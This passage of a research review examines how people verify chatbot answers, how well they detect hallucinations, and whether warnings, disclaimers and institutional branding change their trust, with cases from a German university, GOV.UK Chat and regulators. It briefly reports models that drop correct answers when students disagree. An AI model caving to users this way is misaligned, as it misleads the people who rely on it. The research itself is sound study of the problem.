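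Unchanged trust can come from existing skepticism rather than complacency. One participant had been very skeptical from the start, so a false answer would not have surprised them. Some of the lost trust probably came from the survey itself, which showed participants an example of a hallucination. One participant wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

Among respondents, 38% said they always verify what they receive, 51% said it depends on the situation, and 11% said they never do. Other surveys give very different figures. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 68% said they always verify factual content. Ryser and colleagues also cite two other surveys. In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In a survey by the consulting firm EY, fewer than a third of users regularly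 checked AI output (27% in Germany).

Some of these results are more compatible than they look. Someone who checks only important answers could truthfully report both checking AI output and relying on it unchecked, so how careful they seem depends on the wording of the question. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 62% left at least some answers unchecked, close to the 66% in the global survey.

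The surveys asked about checking answers, not about how accurate people believe the answers are, so none of these percentages shows whether the public overestimates chatbots' accuracy. In the global survey, over half of employees reported mistakes at work from relying too much on AI, but they could report only the mistakes that somebody had discovered.

People who say they always check answers may not do so. Some participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they always checked, but also said they accepted summaries uncritically. They may have made an exception for summaries because checking one properly means reading the original text, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

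Many people also decide what to check based on the stakes. One participant trusted the chatbot "100%" when a mistake would not matter, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Participants reported checking more in academic and professional work. If people at the German university did the same, they would have checked its chatbot often, because they used it almost entirely for work or study. More checking should have exposed more errors, but they reported fewer from the university's chatbot than from ChatGPT, so stakes alone do not explain the gap.

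Some of the checks people describe can also reveal more than others. In Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey of students, about 70% of the comments on checking involved another source, such as lecture slides, a textbook or a test run of the code. The other 30% involved going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was.

Repeating a question can expose a guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, but some errors are the same each time. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twenty mechanics questions, 100 times each. On two questions, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so a student who repeated either one would have become more confident in the error.

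Some of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students wrongly thought that the model looks up answers in a database and invents one when it finds no entry. Anyone who believes this could easily take a repeated answer as proof that the entry exists. They might also expect a university's chatbot to have the university's own records, in which case the logo would influence what they check. Nobody seems to have tested this.

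### What people do when researchers record them

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, observed 199 people answering six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot, click a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

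Most participants did the same thing for every question. 82 people visited ordinary websites (as opposed to other AI tools) for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation in this kind of checking that the measured factors did not explain, and differences between questions accounted for almost none.

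Whether the chatbot's answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it (p = 0.92). People visited ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this did not lead them to check the wrong answers in particular.

These habits do not match what participants wrote afterwards about how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. The largest group, 115 people, described checking under certain conditions, but only 54 participants had visited ordinary websites for some questions and not for others. At least 61 of the 115 had therefore visited them for all six questions or for none. Their descriptions may still have been honest, since someone who checks only difficult questions would have checked all six here, and others may have used AI tools selectively.

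Checking more websites did not clearly help people answer correctly, partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. For example, the correct answer to the biodiversity question was Colombia. When the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela, a participant who checked Wikipedia's article on megadiverse countries would have found apparent support for the error.

People who consulted other AI tools more gave more correct answers, but they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more. The tools may therefore not have been the reason for the difference. People who think of asking a second chatbot may just be better at this kind of task.

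Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary websites. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had just checked six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but this association does not show which came first either.

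People probably check less in everyday life than they did in this experiment. The page offered a search button, participants earned a small bonus for correct answers, and they knew the extension was tracking them. Most people who started the survey left after learning about the extension, so those who remained may also be unusual. Even so, 28% of participants opened no outside sources.

The experiment also gives a hint about how a logo might work. Half of the participants saw a "warm" version of the chatbot, which used emojis and enthusiastic phrases. These participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often (p = 0.03), but the warm version did not clearly affect whether they checked answers. If a logo also increased agreement without clearly affecting checking, that would fit the nearly equal caution scores in the German survey. This evidence is thin, because the warm version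 did not significantly reduce how often people chose the right answer when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.35), and emojis are a very different cue from a university crest.

### Doubting an answer and accepting it anyway

People who question a chatbot's answer can still accept its errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to make plausible errors. Participants summarized an article about sneezing, planned a trip to Copenhagen, and ranked fifteen items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The researchers then looked for behavior associated with keeping many or few of the errors.

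In the travel task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards. In the summary task, people who kept few errors more often read carefully early on. Several of them said they had an outline or idea of their own before they used the chatbot's text, which would have given them something to compare its answers with.

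Some participants challenged the chatbot and then gave in. In the survival task, records show that nine people who relied heavily on its ranking paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. People in this group asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The false ranking for the moon put matches third and oxygen eighth, while the experts' ranking put oxygen first and matches last. One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me".

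The task did not allow outside sources, so these people could only ask the chatbot or rely on their own knowledge. But students who "check" an answer by asking the same model again choose to put themselves in a similar position.

Liu and colleagues had told their chatbot to defend its errors. A chatbot in ordinary use might back down when challenged, but that would not always help the user. Shoufan and Esmaeil's students described some models that persisted in a wrong answer and others that gave up a right one because the student disagreed. A user who does not know the answer cannot tell from the chatbot's reaction whether their objection was correct.

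The recordings do not show that copying, or skipping the initial reading, causes people to keep errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, and those who were short of time or poorly motivated might both paste more and correct less. The link between hesitation and reliance comes from only nine people in one task.

### How many errors students find when asked to look

Tests of user detection remove one source of uncertainty, because participants know they are supposed to judge the answer. The results still vary widely. In *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, Dang and Nguyen tested 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school, and only 20% identified the error in an AI-generated answer.

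These students had good reasons to try. According to the researchers' account in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, the question counted for 15% of the assessment grade. Their instructions were to judge the econometrics and ignore the style, and they had course materials and other resources available.

Students were more likely to find the error if they had strong grades, were good at interpretation and writing, and were skeptical of AI. Skill at applying memorized knowledge helped less. After receiving solutions and feedback, students who had missed the error did as well on the final exam as those who had found it. Missing the error does not seem to reflect a lasting lack of ability, but the exam result does not show that these students would catch the next chatbot error.

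Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions written by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time and the right ones 21% of the time.

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Deutsch and Oca used short multiple-choice problems in basic physics, which their participants had studied and could work out themselves to compare answers. The business students had to find a mistake in a written answer from ChatGPT 3.5, and may have had no single result to compare it with. The engineering students were also volunteers, who may have been more confident in the subject than their classmates. So neither 20% nor 92% is a general rate at which students detect hallucinations.

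The engineering students' high detection rate is also less useful because they suspected so many correct answers. If 5 of 100 everyday answers were wrong and the students judged all 100 as they did in the test, they would reject about 4.6 of the wrong answers and 20 of the 95 correct ones. Fewer than one in five of the answers they rejected would then be wrong. They would probably suspect fewer answers of both kinds if nobody had asked them to look for errors.

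Students who used AI more frequently were less accurate at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). Heavy use might make people less critical, or students who struggle with physics might use AI more. Students who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to do worse, although this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). People's own ratings of how well they spot errors therefore can't replace a test of that ability.

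### Why a model's score does not predict the user's result

A benchmark also cannot show how well people will do with a model's help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and decide what to do, such as whether to seek care. Some had help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever resources they normally would. The table gives Blanchard and colleagues' summary of the results.

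| Task | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Choose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who had a model's help did no better than the control group. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the gap can come from how users and the model interact as well as from the model's errors.

In a benchmark, the model typically receives a complete description of the case, and researchers score its answer. A user must first decide which symptoms to mention, then recognize the right suggestion and act on it. As a hypothetical example, if users mention the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the model then names the right condition 90% of the time, and users choose it from the suggestions 55% of the time, they would be right in only about 35% of cases (0.70 × 0.90 × 0.55). Raising the model's 90% to 100%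 would increase this only to about 39%.

There is no standard amount to subtract from a benchmark score to estimate how well users will do. The drop was about 60 percentage points for identifying conditions but only about 12 for choosing what to do. The models are also old now, and the drop might be smaller with a newer one that asks about missing symptoms.

The final answers alone don't show whether people trusted the models too much or too little. Someone who named the wrong condition may have believed a false suggestion, rejected a correct one, or never received the correct one because they left out a symptom. More skepticism would have helped only in the first case.

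The 12-point gap between the German chatbots on TruthfulQA may therefore not carry over to daily work, where users write their own questions and can add details or ask again. The gap could shrink, disappear or reverse in their conversations, even if a larger benchmark test confirmed it.

### How checking affects the number of errors people report

People who check little have fewer chances to discover that a chatbot was wrong. Let *a* be the chance that someone notices an error just by reading, *c* the share of answers they check, and *s* the chance that a check exposes an error. If they check right and wrong answers equally often, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chance that they notice a given error is:

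*d* = *a* + (1 − *a*)·*c*·*s*

Suppose two people each receive 100 answers from the same chatbot, 10 of them wrong. Each person notices 10% of the errors just by reading, and checking a wrong answer has a 70% chance of exposing an error they missed. The first person checks 10% of the answers and finds 1.6 errors on average, while the second checks 60% and finds 4.8. The second person would report about three times as many hallucinations from an equally accurate chatbot.

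This makes it risky to compare people who use different chatbots, since one group may be more inclined to check. The main comparison by Hannig and colleagues avoids much of this problem because the same people rated both systems. If checking is mostly a personal habit, these people would have checked both about equally, which fits their nearly identical caution scores. But each participant in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues used only one chatbot, so the experiment does not show whether people keep the same habit when they switch chatbots.

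At the benchmark's error rates, the university's chatbot would receive fewer reports than ChatGPT if users' detection rate for it fell below 76% of their rate for ChatGPT. A moderate change in habit would be enough to cause this. With the same invented values for reading and checking, someone who checks 40% of ChatGPT's answers would fall below that threshold if they checked fewer than about 27% of the university chatbot's.

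The German survey might have missed such a change. Respondents rated a statement about checking "important information", so someone who verifies one important figure a month and nothing else could truthfully give the highest rating for both chatbots. The near-equal scores are evidence against a large drop in how often people check what they consider important, but they provide little evidence about how often people check other answers or how many answers they considered important.

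An organization that judges its chatbot by complaints faces the same uncertainty. Few complaints may mean that the chatbot is accurate or that few users check its answers, and the organization cannot tell which without testing a sample of the answers itself.

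## Experiments on warnings, and regulators who require them

ChatGPT displays a permanent warning below its text box. Hannig and colleagues recommend that the German university add one to its own chatbot, which would cost almost nothing. In experiments, warnings have made people somewhat better at recognizing false answers, but the evidence that they change people's decisions is weaker. A warning would probably narrow the gap in noticed hallucinations, at least until users stopped paying attention to it.

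### Belief in false answers

The best evidence for a warning comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 419 US adults. Each person read 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Six answers were genuine, six contained a subtle invention, and six a gross one. For one question, the true answer was "white", the subtle invention was a "pale violet hue", and the gross one was neon green, supposedly a secret kept by the world's space agencies.

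About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The others saw the same answers without it. The researchers blurred all logos, so they tested the warning separately from branding. Participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and the researchers counted a false answer as recognized if a participant rated it 1 or 2.

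| Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of subtly false answers | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of grossly false answers | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Subtly false answers recognized | 25% | 32% |
| Grossly false answers recognized | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered belief in false answers but not in genuine ones. The result for genuine answers is fairly informative because its margin of error is only about 0.1 points. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that ChatGPT's warning made users in the German survey suspect correct answers.

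The results also give a rough estimate of how much a missing warning could matter. People without the warning recognized about 80% as many subtle errors and 84% as many gross errors as people with it. At the benchmark's error rates, an effect this size would not quite explain the survey result, because the university's chatbot would get fewer reports than ChatGPT only if its users recognized less than 76% as many errors as they would with a warning. The effect would be large enough if the chatbots were equally accurate.

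This estimate may be too high or too low for everyday use. It may be too high because the researchers attached the warning to each answer, where it is harder to overlook than a line below a text box. It may be too low because everyone had to rate each answer's accuracy, which already reminded them that answers could be wrong, so a warning might add more in ordinary use. The researchers also told the model to invent the errors, and few current chatbots would make a mistake as obvious as the neon green one.

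Even with the warning, participants failed to recognize about two thirds of the subtle errors. They clicked "dislike" on more answers than people without the warning did (31% against 27%), and the increase was limited to false answers, so a warning might help an organization that uses feedback buttons to find its chatbot's mistakes. But the warning barely changed how often people liked or shared answers.

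### A dispute over one experiment

Hannig and colleagues also base their recommendation on an experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which tested three ways of getting people to rely on a chatbot's advice only when it is good. According to Hannig and colleagues, a persistent disclaimer worked best of the three in a complex problem-solving task. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues stress instead that the three methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

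The experiment had 400 participants, with about 100 assigned to each method and 100 given plain advice. They answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad. In the disclaimer group, it always ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

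Bo and colleagues looked only at cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. To get the appropriate reliance ratio, they divided the rate at which people followed advice that would have improved their answer by the rate at which they followed advice that would not. A ratio of 1 means people followed good and bad advice at the same rate, and a higher ratio means they were better at choosing between them. For the jars, the results depend on how far people had to move toward the advice to count as following it.

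| Task | Followed good advice (without → with disclaimer) | Followed bad advice (without → with disclaimer) | Ratio (without → with disclaimer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% | 1.17 → 1.62 |
| Jars, any move toward the advice | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% | 1.07 → 1.17 |
| Jars, more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% | 1.32 → 1.38 |
| Jars, almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% | 1.45 → 1.91 |

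Both descriptions of the experiment are accurate. Hannig and colleagues describe the disclaimer's effect on the LSAT questions, where it was the only method that significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Blanchard and colleagues describe the results for all three methods on both tasks, and no method significantly improved the ratio on the jar task.

The LSAT result is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.04 suggests. The p-values appear to be one-sided, because the researchers report p = 0.5 for two groups with the same rate, and a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test of the LSAT result would give about 0.08. The researchers also compared three methods on two tasks. If none of the methods worked, at least one of six independent comparisons would still give p ≤ 0.04 about a fifth of the time.

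The disclaimer group followed bad advice less often in every row of the table, which makes a real reduction in overreliance more likely. For the jars, however, they were also less likely to follow good advice fully or mostly. On the LSAT questions, their final answers were not significantly more accurate than those of people without a disclaimer. The experiment therefore gives some support for adding a warning, but only weak evidence that warnings help people tell good answers from bad.

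### Warnings on coursework and medical cases

A classroom trial more closely resembled the situation at the German university. In March and April 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university a GPT-4 tutor for a databases assignment (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*). For some of them, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem".

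The tutor did badly on the first question. Students answered it alone, and their scores fell by an average of 0.10 points out of 1 when they revised their answers with the tutor's help. Scores fell by 0.05 points among students who saw the reminders and by 0.14 among the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The reminders may not have been the only cause, because the researchers produced them by adding an instruction to the system prompt, which could also have changed the tutor's explanations.

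Students' comments on the tutor suggest that institutional approval can matter more to some users than a warning. One student would not trust the tutor's output unless the professor guaranteed it, and another would keep using it mainly because the instructor had approved it. But most of the 33 students who compared the university's tutor with ChatGPT preferred ChatGPT, even though both used models from the same company. One wrote that the tutor seemed like "gpt 1 in comparison".

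*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the warning that ChatGPT uses: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In each of three cases, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% of the time without one.

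The paper's title claims more than the result supports, because the confidence interval is so wide that the warning could have cut the rate of changes to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The students also took little of the advice to begin with, so a warning could not reduce that much further. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already close to its minimum. In the LSAT task, by contrast, people who saw no disclaimer followed more than half of the bad advice.

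The trial also could not show whether a warning helps people catch errors. The researchers had deliberately made every case fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily accepting a false answer. Students who kept their diagnosis explained their disagreement with the AI more often if they had seen the warning (60% against 51%, p = 0.059). The warning may have made them think more critically, but the difference could be due to chance.

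### A warning after a misleading article

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, used the same ChatGPT warning differently. In their first experiment, 603 US adults in six groups read an article. Most groups read a ChatGPT-written, one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some groups were told that ChatGPT had written it, and one of these saw the warning after the article. After a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with claims, such as that lower taxes for companies and high earners would benefit all of society.

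The warning had no significant effect on how much the article influenced people's answers (p = 0.64). In a further analysis, the data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. Its effect on trust in AI was less clear (p = 0.11).

Another group read a longer text before the article, 174 words on how AI systems pick up human biases and sometimes make false claims. This group trusted AI-generated information in general less than people who had read only the article, but the article influenced both groups about equally. A second experiment with 620 people had similar results.

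A correction worked better. In the second experiment, one group read the article and then a short note saying that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and giving the main criticisms of the theory. The article influenced this group significantly less. Spearing and colleagues detected no influence in a group that received both the earlier text and the correction.

This study was about persuasion on a political question, not factual errors in answers people had asked for. Someone can agree that tax cuts benefit society without believing any particular false claim. The findings are therefore better evidence about the limits of general suspicion than about how many invented references a warning would help a student notice.

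### When readers can use a warning

The effects differ partly because the tasks differed. A participant can respond to a warning by lowering a rating from 4 to 3, but a student choosing a diagnosis can only keep it or change it. Many people could become a little more doubtful without any of them changing their decision, so rating scales can detect small changes that a count of decisions often misses.

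People also need some way to tell which answers are wrong, and a general warning doesn't give them one because it is the same for every answer. It may still help readers who know enough to spot an error once they start looking. Many of the false answers in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues conflicted with common knowledge, and the researchers suggest that their relatively well-educated participants may have been unusually good at telling true from false. People can also rework a logic question, but they can't tell from a photograph whether a jar holds 600 or 850 jellybeans, so a warning about an estimate can only make them more cautious about all advice. Spearing and colleagues likewise suspect that their participants became more skeptical but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the article.

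A warning below the university's chatbot would therefore help most with errors that users know enough to recognize themselves, such as a false claim about a researcher's own field. It would help with other errors only if it made people check the chatbot's answers.

These experiments offer little evidence on whether warnings lead people to look things up. Bo and colleagues told participants to verify the advice but had also asked them not to use outside sources. In the study by Spearing and colleagues, participants saw "Check important info" and then did a word puzzle. The review by Blanchard and colleagues lists both experiments and the medical trial as measuring only reliance. Warnings could mainly affect whether people check, and these studies would not have detected that.

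### Whether repeated warnings fade

People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes. If a chatbot is wrong in 5% of its answers, a permanent warning appears beside 19 correct answers for every wrong one, and users may learn that they can usually ignore it. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and caution that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over time. They did not test this, because each participant saw the disclaimer only four times.

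Participants in the study by Nahar and colleagues saw a warning 18 times in about 15 minutes, and it still had an effect on average. The published averages do not show whether the effect was smaller by the end. ChatGPT has displayed some version of its warning since at least September 2023, so a regular user in 2025 could have seen it thousands of times.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) presents a survey of 52 people as evidence that people stop noticing disclaimers. Participants read short texts on finance, medicine and AI with no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. They rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5, and its placement made no significant difference to their ratings. But the survey did not measure whether the effect declined with repetition, so it cannot show that people had become used to disclaimers.

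People reported an average influence of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, almost as high as the 3.26 for the banner. Asking people whether a warning influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its effect. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If many people react this way, a warning could have the opposite of its intended effect, but a single comment does not show how common this reaction is.

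If most ChatGPT users had stopped noticing its warning by 2025, the lack of a warning in the university's chatbot would be a poor explanation for the gap in the German survey, because those users would not have been much more alert in ChatGPT. Adding a warning to the university's chatbot would then help for a few weeks at most, mainly with new users. A study of whether the warning keeps working would have to follow people for months.

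### More specific warnings

A warning could be more useful if it appeared only when users needed it. Hannig and colleagues suggest alerts when someone asks for medical, legal or financial advice, and reminders to check links. Users might take longer to tune out these alerts than a permanent warning because they would see them less often. But none of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compared risky topics with safer ones in the same experiment, so it is still unclear whether people would examine an answer more closely because of its topic.

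A medical alert also marks answers where a mistake would be serious, which are not necessarily the answers most likely to be wrong. A chatbot might be more accurate about common medicines than about the university's own exam rules. To help users find errors, warnings would have to appear on the types of questions the chatbot most often gets wrong.

Marking uncertain passages is meant to do this within a single answer. As one of their three methods, Bo and colleagues highlighted words in strong red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. On the LSAT questions, people followed bad advice less often when it was highlighted this way than when it was plain (38% against 56%). They also seemed to follow good advice less often (52% against 66%), although that drop could be due to chance. They considered the highlighted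 advice less accurate and less helpful. Li and Aral found that orange highlighting lowered trust in AI search results.

One problem is that a low probability for a word does not mean the claim is doubtful. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" in a correct statement, or give a high probability to every word of a common misconception. Users would need to know this to interpret the colors correctly, and Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had calculated the colors. Highlighting might work better if it marked doubtful claims instead of low-probability words.

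Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A university could, for example, tell users that its chatbot cannot search the web and often invents references.

In an invented example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of which contain references. Eight of those 20 answers are wrong, as are 4 of the other 80. A user who checks 20 answers at random would find 2.4 errors on average, while one who checks the 20 with references would find 8. Knowing the description, a user can therefore find more errors with the same amount of checking. The example optimistically assumes that a check always exposes an error.

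Before writing such a description, the university would have to find out where its chatbot fails by testing it on questions that students and staff actually ask, and repeat the test when the model changes. Users can't easily do this themselves, and Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that even experts may struggle to identify which tasks an AI performs poorly.

A specific correction is possible only after someone has found an error, but some errors recur. If the chatbot keeps giving last year's thesis deadline, the university could display the right one above the chat. Like the correction in the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, this notice would give users the correct information, which a general warning does not.

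### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include some warnings in the answers themselves. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models three times each and counted the answers that contained a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024, and 0.97% for those from 2025.

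The models may still have urged caution in other ways, because the researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Such advice may be more useful to a patient than a reminder that the chatbot isn't a doctor. The averages also combine models with very different rates. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%.

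Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret medical images, and they report that the disclaimer rate fell to 1.05% in 2025. That figure does not fit their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from that year, gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put the average at about 10% even if the other three gave none. The decline they report for written questions does not have this problem.

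In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, where a wrong answer can also do serious harm. An organization that wants warnings on all risky topics therefore cannot rely on the model to add them.

The researchers tested the models through programming interfaces, so their figures do not cover permanent notices on a website. But the German university also uses its model through such an interface, and ChatGPT's notice is part of OpenAI's website, not the model. GPT-4o's disclaimer rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% in May to zero by November 2024, just before the university introduced its chatbot. An institution that rents a model may therefore have to supply any warning itself.

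### Regulators and permanent notices

While disclaimers were disappearing from chatbots' answers, Italy's consumer regulator, the Italian Competition Authority (2026), was pressing companies to put them next to the chat. In April 2026, it closed three investigations into whether AI companies had properly informed consumers about hallucinations. The investigations concerned the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and the Turkish company behind NOVA AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots. The regulator closed the cases without finding that any of the companies had broken the law, after they made binding promises, known as commitments.

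As a result, all three now display a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window. They also agreed to tell people, before they register or pay, that answers may be unreliable and need checking. DeepSeek promised to invest in reducing hallucinations but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

NOVA AI also agreed to explain that it only provides a single interface to other chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. The German university's chatbot likewise gives access to models built by outside companies, and most users in the survey did not fully understand how it worked. However, the Italian cases dealt with commercial practices and do not establish what a public university must tell its students.

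A New York bill, published by the State Senate, would have gone further by requiring the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" that its output may be inaccurate. This wording seems broad enough to cover a university that rents a model and runs its own website for it. The legislature passed the bill in March 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026).

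In November, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a New York bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that two of the lawmakers behind the bill introduced it after Meta's chatbot falsely claimed that they and several colleagues had been accused of sexual harassment. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies lobbied against it. Hochul objected that the bill might violate free-speech protections because it would also apply to artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, and she did not argue that warnings are ineffective.

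### Informing people without changing what they do

A warning may still be worth requiring even if it has little effect on behavior. People deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or use one for their thesis have a reasonable claim to know that it invents facts, even if most then use it as before. For that purpose, they need to read the warning only once, so it does not matter if they later stop noticing it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 18% of language model users did not know about hallucinations.

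The German university already informs its users in this sense, because its login page carries a warning. A line in the chat would instead remind people while they read an answer. The case for it depends on whether reminders work, and the experiment by Nahar and colleagues is the main evidence that they do.

The known drawbacks of warnings are small. In that experiment, the warning did not reduce belief in genuine answers, and in the one by Bo and colleagues, the disclaimer took little extra time to read. Participants did find advice somewhat less helpful when it came with a disclaimer, which may be one reason companies prefer to leave disclaimers out.

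A greater risk is that an organization will treat the warning as a substitute for testing its chatbot. A warning leaves the checking to users, who can examine only a few answers and often lack the knowledge to judge them. Some students in the Canadian trial objected to this. One wanted a guarantee that mistakes in the tutor's answers would count against the tutor "and not on me". A university cannot promise that its chatbot will always be right, but it can test the chatbot on common questions, correct recurring errors, and tell users which kinds of answers most need checking.

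## Official chatbots in public use: GOV.UK Chat and other cases

GOV.UK, the British government's main website, is one of the country's best-known brands, and more than 11 million people visit it each week. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, began building GOV.UK Chat in 2023 to answer questions using the site's own pages. In early tests, some users overestimated the chatbot's accuracy because they trusted GOV.UK. GDS then redesigned the warnings, cut the share of inaccurate answers by more than half, and released the chatbot to the public in 2026. The government has published much of what it learned from the project.

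### Why some users thought the answers could not be wrong

For its first large pilot, in 2023, GDS invited 1,000 people to try a version of GOV.UK Chat that ran on GPT-3.5. The system searched GOV.UK for pages relevant to each question, and the model wrote an answer from them. The German university's chatbot had no such source of facts, so the GOV.UK name was probably a better sign of accuracy than the university's crest.

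In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the Government Digital Service (GDS) reported that GOV.UK Chat's answers fell short of the accuracy the site needs. The chatbot also invented information in a few cases, mostly after ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Of the 157 people who answered a follow-up survey, nearly 70% found the answers useful. But GDS found that some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because they associated GOV.UK with credibility and a duty of care.

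GDS gave more detail in November 2024, in *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Its designers had shown people several versions of the chatbot, some with deliberately provocative changes such as a different logo. They found that people took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. Some users also held one or more of these beliefs:

- Answers could not be inaccurate, because the information came from GOV.UK.
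- Answers would be inaccurate only if users made mistakes in their questions.
- Users would be able to spot any inaccuracies themselves.

The first belief is understandable, but a model can leave out a condition or misread a page even when every page is correct. The second could lower the number of errors people report. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a tax deadline and blames their own wording has noticed the error but may not attribute it to the chatbot. If users of the German university's chatbot did this more often than ChatGPT users, they would report fewer hallucinations even if both groups were equally alert. The German survey did not ask whom people blamed.

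These accounts are the most direct evidence that an institution's brand can make people underestimate a chatbot's errors, because GDS heard this reasoning from users of a real service, while Hannig and colleagues could only infer it. GDS also had little reason to exaggerate a problem with its own product. But GDS does not report how many users reasoned this way, and it describes no comparison group that used the same chatbot without the GOV.UK brand. Some users might have trusted any chatbot too much and mentioned GOV.UK because it was an obvious reason to give. The accounts also don't show that people who trusted the brand noticed fewer errors.

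### Replacing the notice on the start page

GDS first put a short warning on the chatbot's start page, then tried a separate page that people saw before they began. Neither worked well enough, which suggests that the German university's only warning, on its login page, may not be enough either.

The designers then moved the warning into the chat. When people first opened the chatbot, messages appeared one at a time, with pauses long enough to read each. They explained what hallucination is and that a false answer can sound confident. People then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". Each answer came with links to the pages it was based on, under the heading "check this answer".

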